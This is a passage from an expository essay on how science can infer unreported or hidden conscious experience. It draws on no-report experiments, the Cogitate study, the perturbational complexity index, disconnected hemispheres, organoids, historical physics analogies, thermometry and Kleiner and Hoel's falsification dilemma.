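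The P3b therefore seems to reflect how people use what they see. The evidence about the frontal cortex is less clear, because fMRI can easily miss a change in a small number of neurons. In a 2022 study, Vishal Kapoor and colleagues recorded directly from neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys and, without relying on any trained report, could tell which of two rival patterns an animal was seeing. According to Mudrik and colleagues' summary of the literature, frontal activity usually falls a great deal when people don't have to report, but activity in some parts, such as the inferior frontal cortex, usually remains linked to what they see.

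Block has objected that removing the need to report an experience doesn't stop subjects from thinking about it. Someone lying in a scanner with nothing to do will probably notice when the pattern changes and think about it, and so might a bored monkey. The remaining frontal activity could reflect these thoughts. To exclude them, researchers would need experiences that people have but don't think about at all, and participants could hardly confirm afterwards that they had had such experiences.

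No-report experiments also can't detect hidden qualia, because participants still have access to what they experience even when they don't report it. Frässle's participants could have said at any time which pattern they saw, and the researchers relied on this to check the eye movements.

### A test of two theories

In 2025, the Cogitate collaboration, which brings together supporters of rival theories of consciousness, published a large test of two of them. One was Dehaene and Naccache's version of workspace theory, which gives the frontal cortex an important role. The other was integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a system affect one another as a unified whole. Its supporters think the back of the cortex has the right structure for consciousness and that consciousness doesn't require access.

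The two sides agreed on predictions beforehand. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with fMRI, MEG or, in patients with epilepsy, implanted electrodes. People watched for particular targets, so most images required no response.

| | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
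|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | At the back of the cortex | In the frontal cortex too | Both areas carried information about the kind of image, but the frontal cortex carried little about some other details |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image, at the back | A burst in the frontal cortex when the image appears and another when it vanishes | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the image; the second frontal burst was mostly missing |
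| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Frontal and visual areas, briefly | Some frontal and visual areas did; the lasting synchrony at the back was missing |

The missing second burst is a problem for workspace theory, because people could presumably tell when the image vanished, and under that theory a change in experience is a change in the workspace. The missing synchrony is a problem for integrated information theory, in which consciousness depends on how areas interact. Mudrik and Pitts, who helped lead the collaboration, take the mixed results as support for combining the two kinds of theory. Their view, as described by Mudrik and colleagues, is that the back of the brain may mainly supply the content of experience and the front may mainly provide access to it.

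The experiment provides little evidence about experience without access, because the images were clear and participants could access all of them. The lasting activity at the back of the brain might be the experience itself, or unconscious processing that helps keep the image available. Both theories could also be revised to fit the results, because their general claims about consciousness don't determine exactly what an EEG or fMRI recording should show.

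### Echoes of a magnetic pulse

A measure of consciousness for people who can't respond should not depend on a task. The best tested is probably the perturbational complexity index, or PCI, which Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced in 2013. Massimini has compared the method to knocking on the brain and listening to the echo. It has five steps:

1. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which causes an electric current in a small area of cortex. The pulse bypasses the senses, so the person doesn't have to see, hear or understand anything.
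2. About 60 EEG electrodes record the brain's response over roughly the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse many times and average the recordings.
3. A computer estimates where in the cortex the response occurred. It fills in a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment, writing 1 where the activity is clearly above its usual level and 0 elsewhere.
4. A compression program, similar to the ones that make zip files, counts how many different patterns it needs to describe the grid.
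5. The researchers divide this count by the number expected for a random grid of the same size with the same proportion of 1s.

If the grid has *L* entries and the program finds *c* patterns, the result is:

PCI = *c* log₂ *L* / (*L* × *H*)

*H* is 1 when half the entries are 1s, and smaller when either digit is more common. A response that stays near the coil leaves most of the grid empty, and what activity there is tends to be simple. If the whole cortex rises and falls together, the rows repeat one another. Both kinds of response compress well and score low. A response scores high only if the pulse affects many areas and they respond differently from one another. The idea came from integrated information theory, but one can use the index without accepting the theory.

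In the 2013 study, healthy people who were awake scored between 0.44 and 0.67, while people in deep sleep or under one of several anaesthetics scored between 0.12 and 0.31. In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested 150 people, including brain-injured patients who could communicate. Some of the healthy participants had been dreaming or had taken ketamine, under which people can be unresponsive yet have vivid experiences that they describe later. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error.

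The researchers chose the threshold to fit those results, so the next group is a fairer test. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, 36 scored above the threshold, as did nine of 43 patients (21%) in the vegetative state. The second figure is close to the one in five patients in a coma or vegetative state who followed commands covertly in Bodien's study, but the two methods may not identify the same people, since only the command test requires language.

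For someone whose brain once worked normally, a high score is good evidence of consciousness, especially since the index did well with dreamers, who were cut off from the world. A low score is harder to interpret. The researchers counted deep sleep and anaesthesia as unconscious when people woke up and reported no experience, but those people might have had experiences and formed no memory of them, as Shiller suggests about sleep. If he is right, part of the calibration is wrong, and the index distinguishes experiences people can later report from ones they can't. There is little positive reason to believe this, but the validation data could not have revealed it.

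### Islands of awareness

In 2020, Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Massimini asked whether there could be "islands of awareness", conscious systems that receive nothing from the outside world or the body and cannot act on either. Their candidates were brains kept alive outside the body, lab-grown neural tissue and the hemispheres that surgeons disconnect to treat severe epilepsy. A disconnected hemisphere is the closest medical case to Cohen and Dennett's isolated colour areas, though it is much larger and has also lost its connections with the brainstem and thalamus.

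The first evidence came from fMRI. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) studied two children after the operation. Blood flow in the isolated hemisphere had fallen, but its regions still formed organised networks, and a classifier matched the pattern to that of minimally conscious patients. A later study of more patients also found these networks, including one active during daydreaming, and suggested that the hemisphere might have dreams of its own. However, similar networks can persist in coma, deep sleep and general anaesthesia, so they are weak evidence of experience.

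In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, examined EEG recordings of ten awake children, made before surgery and at least six months after it. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of one in the other three.

The team measured slow waves, which rise and fall less than twice a second, and the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the signal's power falls as frequency increases. Activity at 10 cycles a second has a hundredth of the power of activity at one cycle a second if the exponent is −2, and a thousandth if it is −3. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics, but not in locked-in patients or people dreaming on ketamine. Because it compares frequencies, it is less affected than total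 power by a loss of brain tissue.

After surgery, the isolated cortex produced large slow waves, and its exponent fell to values typical of deep anaesthesia and the vegetative state. Activity on the isolated side resembled recordings of other children in deep sleep, while activity on the connected side resembled recordings of children who were awake. In some cases, the pattern was still present years later.

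The isolated tissue was already diseased, but recordings from before surgery make it unlikely that disease alone caused the change. Signals leaking across the scalp from the healthy side don't explain it either, since they should have made the isolated side look more awake. A more serious doubt is whether slow waves mean the same thing in disconnected cortex as in a sleeping brain. Slabs of cortex that experimenters isolate in animals also produce them, so they may result from the loss of the cortex's usual inputs. People woken from deep sleep also sometimes report dreams, so slow waves may not show that experience is absent.

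Still, during slow waves, large groups of neurons fall silent together about once a second, which should disrupt the sustained interaction that both workspace theory and integrated information theory require. Colombo and colleagues say their findings "provisionally support" the conclusion that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. That assessment seems about right. Measuring PCI with a magnetic pulse would be a useful further test, because it needs no sensory pathway.

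### Neurons in a dish

Brain organoids are clumps of tissue, usually a few millimetres across, that researchers grow from human stem cells. They may contain up to a few million neurons. In 2019, Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues reported that their organoids produced increasingly complex electrical rhythms over about ten months. A program trained to estimate the age of premature babies from their EEG could also roughly estimate the age of organoids that were several months old.

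The program used only certain features of the signal, such as the length of the quiet periods between bursts of activity. An organoid can share these features with a baby's brain and lack nearly everything else, including most of the brain's regions and the connections between them. The rhythms show that some development occurs without a body, but they are very weak evidence of experience.

The evidence for experience in an organoid is weaker than in a disconnected hemisphere, which was once part of a brain that supported experience, as the other hemisphere still does. An organoid has no known earlier conscious state to compare it with. Researchers could measure its PCI and spectral exponent, but they calibrated both measures on whole human brains, and an organoid might score low simply because it is small or high simply because its activity is disorderly.

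In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues gave neural tissue inputs and outputs by connecting about 800,000 neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong. Electrodes signalled the ball's position, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The rallies became longer with practice, which is some evidence of learning, but many simple systems can learn and nobody supposes that they feel anything. Cohen and Dennett's point about the loudspeaker applies here too. If a more sophisticated version of the dish ever described an experience, researchers would have to ask whether the tissue had been having experiences all along or had become capable of them when it was connected to the inputs and outputs.

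## Is this like inferring unseen things in physics?

Only the subject of an experience could observe it, and a disconnected hemisphere or a brain organoid could never tell anyone about any experience it had. Physicists accept many things they can't observe directly, and Putnam thought scientists could get evidence of hidden pain in much the same way. The comparison works well for some unexpressed processes and badly for others, mainly because physicists usually have several independent ways to check a claim about something unseen.

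### Cadmium and the doubling universe

A hot gas gives off light at particular wavelengths, which a spectroscope shows as bright lines. A cooler gas absorbs the same wavelengths and leaves dark lines. Each element has its own set of lines, so astronomers can find cadmium in the sun by comparing sunlight with light from cadmium in a laboratory. Putnam imagines a sceptic who objects that chemists have established this rule only under normal conditions, and that conditions on the sun aren't normal. Someone would have to heat cadmium on the sun to satisfy the sceptic.

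Putnam replies that the rule is connected with many others. If other laws that scientists have tested on Earth also hold on the sun, this one must too. The sceptic would have to suppose that those laws fail there, even though the light and radio waves that reach us from the sun fit a vast body of theory based on them. If the laws did fail, that fit would be as surprising as a random process that kept producing coherent English.

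The argument for trusting an X-worlder's V-waves is similar, but it lacks an explanation of the link. Physicists can explain from the structure of a cadmium atom why it emits the lines it does, but nobody can explain from the laws of neuroscience why a certain pattern of activity hurts. The inference can still be reasonable without that explanation, since astronomers identified elements in the sun for about fifty years before anyone could explain the lines. If the X-worlders have human brains, the gap hardly matters. It matters much more for an octopus, because without a theory investigators can't tell which differences between its brain and ours would break the link between the pattern and the pain.

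Putnam's other example from physics concerns meaning. Philosophers often called the hypothesis that everything doubled in length at midnight empty, because rulers would have doubled too and so supposedly nobody could notice. And if "length" just means a relation to a standard object, such as a metre rule, the hypothesis contradicts itself.

Putnam thought both points were wrong. If the speed of light hadn't also changed, a laser pulse would take about 5.1 seconds to reach the moon and return after the doubling, instead of about 2.6, assuming clocks still kept the same time. And "length" can't mean a relation to a standard object, because then it would make no sense to talk about distances in a world that contained fields but no solid objects. Many physicists treat length as a theoretical quantity, like electric charge, which people can measure in countless ways but can't define by any one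 of them.

Pain could be a quantity of this kind. Wincing, complaining and a pattern in the brain would all be ways to detect it, but none of them would define it. This is a good answer to the claim that hidden pain is meaningless, but it doesn't explain how to measure hidden pain. Rulers, radar and surveyors' triangles measure length in different ways and agree, but researchers accepted most measures of pain because those measures matched what people said.

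### Judging a whole research programme

Scientists may not know exactly what they are trying to explain until they have part of the explanation. Sloman gives the example of electromagnetism. As physicists developed theories and techniques, they discovered more electromagnetic phenomena and formed new concepts to describe them. He expects something similar to happen in the study of minds, and thinks researchers are more likely to replace "consciousness" with many precise concepts than to find a single phenomenon behind the word.

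Sloman and Chrisley therefore prefer to judge theories of inner processes by the approach of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, rather than by one decisive test. Lakatos thought that scientists should assess a *research programme*, a family of theories with the same central assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers may keep the central assumptions and change a less important one. Lakatos called a programme progressive if it kept predicting new facts, and degenerating if it didn't. A theory that includes an unobserved self-monitor, for example, would gain credit if it predicted an unfamiliar kind of mistake and psychologists then found people making it.

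We can't argue for a detached process on the grounds that it explains behaviour, because its content has no effect on behaviour. But the theory that implies the process exists might gain support by explaining other processes. Physicists have often accepted unseen things on similar grounds, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly.

### Three elements and a particle

In 1868, astronomers studying the gas at the sun's edge saw a bright yellow line close to the two yellow lines of sodium, but matching neither. Norman Lockyer and the chemist Edward Frankland tried to produce the line from hydrogen in a laboratory and failed. Lockyer came to believe that it belonged to a new element, helium. Many chemists doubted this until 1895, when William Ramsay treated a uranium mineral with acid and collected a gas that gave the yellow line. The gas also gave other lines that astronomers had seen in the sun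 but never identified. Physicists then noticed that the laboratory line had a faint companion, and astronomers found the same companion in sunlight.

Two other elements inferred from unexplained spectral lines turned out not to exist. William Huggins had found green lines in the light of a nebula in 1864, and observers of an eclipse in 1869 found a different green line in the corona, the sun's outer atmosphere. The lines matched no known element, and astronomers came to attribute them to "nebulium" and "coronium". In 1927, Ira Bowen showed that the nebular lines came from oxygen atoms that had lost two electrons. These atoms emit the green light only if they go a long time without colliding, which is possible in a nebula because its gas is much thinner than ordinary laboratory gas. Around 1940, Walter Grotrian and Bengt Edlén traced the coronal lines to highly ionised atoms, and the green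 one to iron that had lost 13 electrons.

At first, the evidence for helium was no better than the evidence for the other two. In each case, astronomers argued that no known element produced the line, so an unknown element must. This assumed that chemists had already seen every line the known elements could produce. They had not seen the lines that oxygen produces in a near-vacuum, or that iron produces at over a million degrees. Lockyer made the same risky assumption about hydrogen and the other known elements, and happened to be right.

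A successful prediction was also not enough. In 1911, the physicist John Nicholson proposed a model of the nebulium atom that fitted several of the nebular lines and predicted another, which astronomers soon reported finding. This was progress by Lakatos's standard, but the atom did not exist. Scientists settled the questions with a different kind of evidence from the original lines. For helium, this was a sample of the gas, and for the others, it was a theory of atoms detailed enough for physicists to calculate the lines' positions from measurements of other lines.

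Putnam's cadmium example is safer than any of these because it starts from a match with something known. The tennis test does too, because a silent patient's brain responds like a healthy volunteer's. An unfamiliar pattern in an organoid is more like the green line in the nebula. Something must be causing the pattern, but researchers would be rash to conclude that the cause was an unfamiliar kind of experience.

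Physicists inferred the neutrino from energy that seemed to be missing when some atomic nuclei decayed and emitted an electron. Decays of the same kind should release the same energy, but the electrons carried varying amounts. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy might not be conserved in each decay. In 1930, Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle carried away the missing energy, and Enrico Fermi soon developed a theory that predicted how the electrons' energies would vary. But in 1934, Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that the particle would almost never interact with matter, and concluded that there was no practical way to observe it.

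They hadn't foreseen nuclear reactors, which produce enormous numbers of antineutrinos, the neutrino's antimatter counterparts. In 1956, Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines reported detecting them near a reactor in South Carolina. Very occasionally, an antineutrino hit a proton in a tank of water and produced a positron and a neutron. The positron caused a flash in the detectors almost at once, and the neutron caused another a few millionths of a second later, when it was absorbed by cadmium dissolved in the water. They recorded about three of these double flashes an hour, and the rate fell when the reactor was off.

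The neutrino was real before anyone knew how to detect it. But physicists knew how it would affect matter if it interacted, so they knew what to look for. An engineer with a memory trace is in a similar position with a detached chess program, because the program changes the voltages inside the computer. But nobody knows what observation would show that the program has experiences, the way a double flash of light showed that neutrinos exist.

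### Thermometers before temperature

An instrument is useful only if investigators know what its readings mean, and for a new quantity this can seem impossible to find out. *Statistics is not measurement* uses early thermometers as an example. To learn how the length of a column of mercury depends on temperature, someone would have to measure the temperature independently, but nobody yet had a reliable way to do that. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination.

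The philosopher Hasok Chang has studied how scientists learned to measure temperature. People began with feelings of hot and cold, and trusted the first instruments because they mostly agreed with those feelings. Later, they used the instruments to correct the feelings. For example, if you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer shows that the water is the same temperature throughout. As *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* explains, scientists developed thermometers and the concept of temperature together, with each stage correcting faults in the one before. Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration".

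Thermometers also disagreed with one another. In the 1840s, Victor Regnault compared them without knowing the true temperature by checking whether thermometers of the same type still agreed when he changed details that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed much better when he varied the density of the air, so he preferred them. Instruments can agree because they share an error, but if two give different readings for the same temperature, at least one is wrong.

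In *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, Michel argues that researchers can calibrate methods for detecting consciousness too. Mckilliam (2025) explains the argument in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*. On this account, researchers have two fallible sources of evidence: what people say they experienced, and how well they can tell stimuli apart, for instance whether a faint pattern tilts left or right. Researchers can use each source to look for errors in the other.

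Mckilliam accepts the conclusion but thinks the comparison with thermometers leaves two problems. The first is that a bucket of water has only one temperature, so if it feels warmer to one hand than to the other, at least one impression must be wrong. But people's experiences may really differ. Most people say imagining their house is a little like seeing it, but some say they see nothing at all, and both groups could be right.

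The second problem is that the alternative measures may depend on introspection. People may treat the ability to tell stimuli apart as a sign of experience only because the two go together in their own case. If so, it is hard to see how a test based on that ability could show that someone's introspection was wrong.

In Putnam's polio example, the virus explained why the symptoms usually occurred together, so doctors could reasonably diagnose unusual cases by the virus rather than the symptoms. Mckilliam recommends a similar method, which he calls natural kind reasoning. In it, researchers repeatedly use inference to the best explanation to find regularities in nature, then use those regularities to identify mistaken reports.

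Mental imagery shows how this might work. In 2022, Lachlan Kay and colleagues reported that people's pupils were smaller when they imagined bright shapes than when they imagined dark ones, and that the difference was greater in people with more vivid imagery. They found no such difference in people who said they had no visual imagery. This is some evidence, beyond their own reports, that these people are describing their experience correctly.

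Researchers are still far from being able to measure consciousness the way a thermometer measures temperature. *On the measurability of consciousness* says that calibration standards are at a very early stage, and mentions a proposal to base one on reports and other behaviour from people, who are assumed to be conscious. Researchers also disagree about the scales they already use. Michel has argued that a common four-step scale for rating the clarity of an experience faces the problem of coordination. *No validity without a theory* (2021) replies that this is true only under certain theoretical assumptions, which the scale's supporters probably don't share.

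### Refuted or untestable?

Kleiner and Hoel (2020) argue in *Falsification and consciousness* that the usual way of testing theories of consciousness has a deeper flaw. Researchers compare a *prediction* about a person's experience, which they derive from the theory and internal data such as a brain scan, with an *inference* about that experience from what the person says or does. If the prediction is that a woman is seeing a dog but she says she sees a cat, either the theory or the inference is wrong.

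The first half of their argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that internal data and reports are independent, so that a system could have different internal workings and still give the same reports.
2. Suppose also that the theory doesn't predict the same experience for every system.
3. For any report, there are then two possible systems, *p* and *p*′, that would both give it, but for which the theory predicts incompatible experiences.
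4. Because the reports are the same, researchers infer the same experience, *e*, in both systems.
5. *e* can't fit two incompatible predictions, so at least one prediction conflicts with the inference.

This is true for every possible report. Unless every inference from a report is wrong, then, the theory is already false.

In a recurrent neural network, for example, signals loop back, so the same units can be used for each step of a task. If the number of steps is fixed, an engineer can "unfold" the network by giving each step its own copy of the units, so that signals only travel forwards. The two networks produce the same outputs, but according to integrated information theory, only the recurrent one could be conscious, because the theory's measure of integration, Φ, is zero in a network without loops.

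A theorist might respond by making predictions depend strictly on reports, for example by claiming that people experience exactly what they report. A prediction could then never conflict with an inference, and anyone could know this without doing an experiment. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that such a theory is either already false or untestable. They put behaviourism in this group, and arguably versions of workspace theory that equate consciousness with information available for report.

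Workspace theory doesn't clearly belong there. Dehaene and Naccache's version also predicts how the brain makes information available, and one of these predictions largely failed in the Cogitate experiment. Their version is therefore testable, but the first half of the dilemma then applies to it.

### Is every report equally good evidence?

The weakest part of the argument is step 4. Ned Block's machine, which prints lines from stored conversations, could print "I'm in pain", but nobody who knew how it worked would take this as evidence of pain. Similarly, people stop trusting a thermometer once they learn its needle is painted on. If the value of a report as evidence depends partly on how the system produced it, researchers can draw different conclusions from the same report by two different systems.

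Kleiner and Hoel discuss a strict version of this reply, in which only human reports count. They object that it makes the behaviour of every other animal irrelevant. If a theory implied that octopuses feel no pain, nothing an octopus did could count against the theory. This is a good reason not to ignore octopus behaviour, but researchers could still give it less weight than human reports.

They also say that human brains alone may be enough for their argument, since experimenters could perhaps change a brain's internal activity, for instance with magnetic pulses, without changing the person's reports. If they did this for every report, many theories would face a serious problem. But that would be an experimental discovery, and it doesn't follow from the fact that engineers can unfold a neural network.

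Giving reports different weights requires deciding which differences between systems matter, and that requires at least a rough theory of consciousness. This reasoning is circular, as early thermometry was. It may be possible to improve the theory and the weights together, but the thermometer makers had many instruments to compare.

Kleiner and Hoel argue that temperature doesn't raise the same difficulty. Physicists can measure the motion of molecules and also read a thermometer, so they have separate access to the two quantities their theory relates. With consciousness, the brain scan and the report both depend on the physical system alone. This contrast seems overstated, because a thermometer reading also depends on the motion of molecules. The reading is evidence about temperature because temperature is roughly the average energy of that motion. Similarly, if an experience is a brain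 process, it can cause a report. The contrast is much stronger for someone who thinks experiences aren't physical.

A follower of Lakatos might say that a theory can survive some failed predictions. Kleiner and Hoel answer that a research programme must be degenerating if it makes a wrong prediction under every acceptable kind of inference. But their answer also assumes that researchers should draw the same inference from the same report, whatever produced the report.

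Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, defends functionalism by arguing that for a broad class of functionalist theories, there are no pairs of systems like *p* and *p*′. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, tries to show that functionalists face the dilemma after all. For any computable relation between inputs and outputs, there is a shortest program that produces it, even if nobody can identify it. A theory whose predictions differ between the original program and the shortest one is refuted as before. If a theory's predictions are always the same for both, they depend only on inputs and outputs, so the theory is untestable.

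Outputs are the wrong evidence for deciding whether a detached process exists, as the two sealed computers illustrate. The shortest program would leave out any detached process, because such a process makes a program longer without affecting its outputs. If matching outputs always justified the same conclusion, no theory that attributes an experience to a detached part of a program could be true.

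Hoel also uses the dilemma to argue that today's language models aren't conscious. A model that doesn't learn while people use it could be replaced by a huge lookup table, and he argues that no testable and informative theory could count the table as conscious. He thinks a theory based on continual learning would escape the dilemma in humans. His conclusion about language models depends on assuming that a testable theory covers every case of consciousness. Someone who believes in hidden qualia would reject that assumption, and someone who thinks an encrypted program could be conscious might reject it too.

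### From clear cases to unclear ones

Defenders of integrated information theory hope to test it on people who can report their experiences, then apply it to cases where no report is possible. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) predicts that Φ will be high in people who are awake or dreaming, and low in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia. The article argues that if evidence from human brains supports the theory, it will provide a plausible basis for answering questions that depend on a theory of consciousness.

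Physicists reason in this way about black holes. No signal can leave a black hole, but most physicists accept what general relativity implies about the region just inside its boundary. The theory has passed many precise tests elsewhere, and it gives no reason to expect anything unusual when matter crosses the boundary. This is probably the closest comparison in physics to a detached process. Similarly, when an accident disconnects part of the brain of the woman who is worrying about her daughter, nothing changes in that part at the moment of disconnection.

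But general relativity has done much better than its rivals in the cases physicists can test. Hoel notes that there are hundreds of theories of consciousness and no agreed way to decide between them. Most of them imply that people are conscious when awake and unconscious under deep anaesthesia, so getting these cases right does little to set one theory apart from the others. Researchers can't calculate Φ exactly for anything like a whole brain, and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes approximations as a main area of ongoing research.

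Theories of consciousness that work for the human brain may also fail outside it. *Consciousness at sea*, citing a review by Anil Seth and Tim Bayne, notes that these theories have mostly focused on perception, especially vision, in awake adult humans. The article calls this an inadequate basis for a theory of all conscious creatures.

Researchers meet the same problem when they try to extend a finding about people to other animals. Some experiments suggest that when there is a gap between a tone and a puff of air to the eye, people learn that the tone predicts the puff only if they are aware of the connection. An animal that can learn this might still not be conscious, because its species might use a different mechanism, or the same mechanism without awareness. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that a forthcoming paper by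 Michel convincingly challenges the assumptions behind arguments that infer animal consciousness from such findings.

The potter Josiah Wedgwood made a mistake of this kind in the 1780s, when he tried to measure the heat of kilns. Mercury boils at 357 °C, so he couldn't use a mercury thermometer. Instead, he used pieces of clay that shrank as they got hotter. He worked out how his clay scale related to the mercury scale at lower temperatures and assumed that the relation stayed the same at higher ones. He therefore put the melting point of silver at about 2,600 °C, when it is actually 962 °C. Other scientists discovered the error because several different methods agreed on much lower figures.

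The complexity index may be as misleading for an organoid as Wedgwood's clay was for the melting point of silver, and researchers have no other methods good enough to reveal the error. Their surprise at a result can't replace such methods. Integrated information theory implies that some fairly simple grids of logic gates have high Φ and are therefore conscious, which many people find absurd. Kleiner and Hoel are right that a strange implication doesn't refute a theory. Edlén's explanation of the coronal lines implied, correctly, that the corona was hundreds of times hotter than the surface of the sun. But physicists could check this against the width of the lines and the corona's radio waves. Nobody has proposed a comparable check on whether a grid of logic gates is conscious.

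### Which hidden processes are like cadmium?

The comparison with physics most supports inferences about withheld and blocked processes in humans. Investigators can compare a person who is hiding pain, or who can't move, with people who have similar brains and can say what they feel. They know roughly what a match would mean, and in many cases the person could later confirm it.

Mental processes that a person can't report are harder to infer. Experiments can establish that the brain of someone with blindsight has processed a line, much as astronomers established that something in a nebula was emitting green light. This doesn't settle whether the person experienced the line, and an unusual brain may produce familiar activity without the experience that normally goes with it. Researchers might answer this question the way scientists learned to measure temperature, if they can find several measures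 that agree and a theory that explains the exceptions.

Whether inferring a detached process is like inferring unseen things in physics depends on what the investigator wants to know. Whether a detached chess game exists is an ordinary engineering question that a memory trace can settle. If a hemisphere supported experience before surgeons disconnected it, investigators have some reason to ask whether it still does, but the slow waves found after surgery show that its activity has changed a great deal. Someone who claims that a program has experiences, when it has never been able to report or act on anything, has no earlier conscious state to point to and no well-tested theory to extend.
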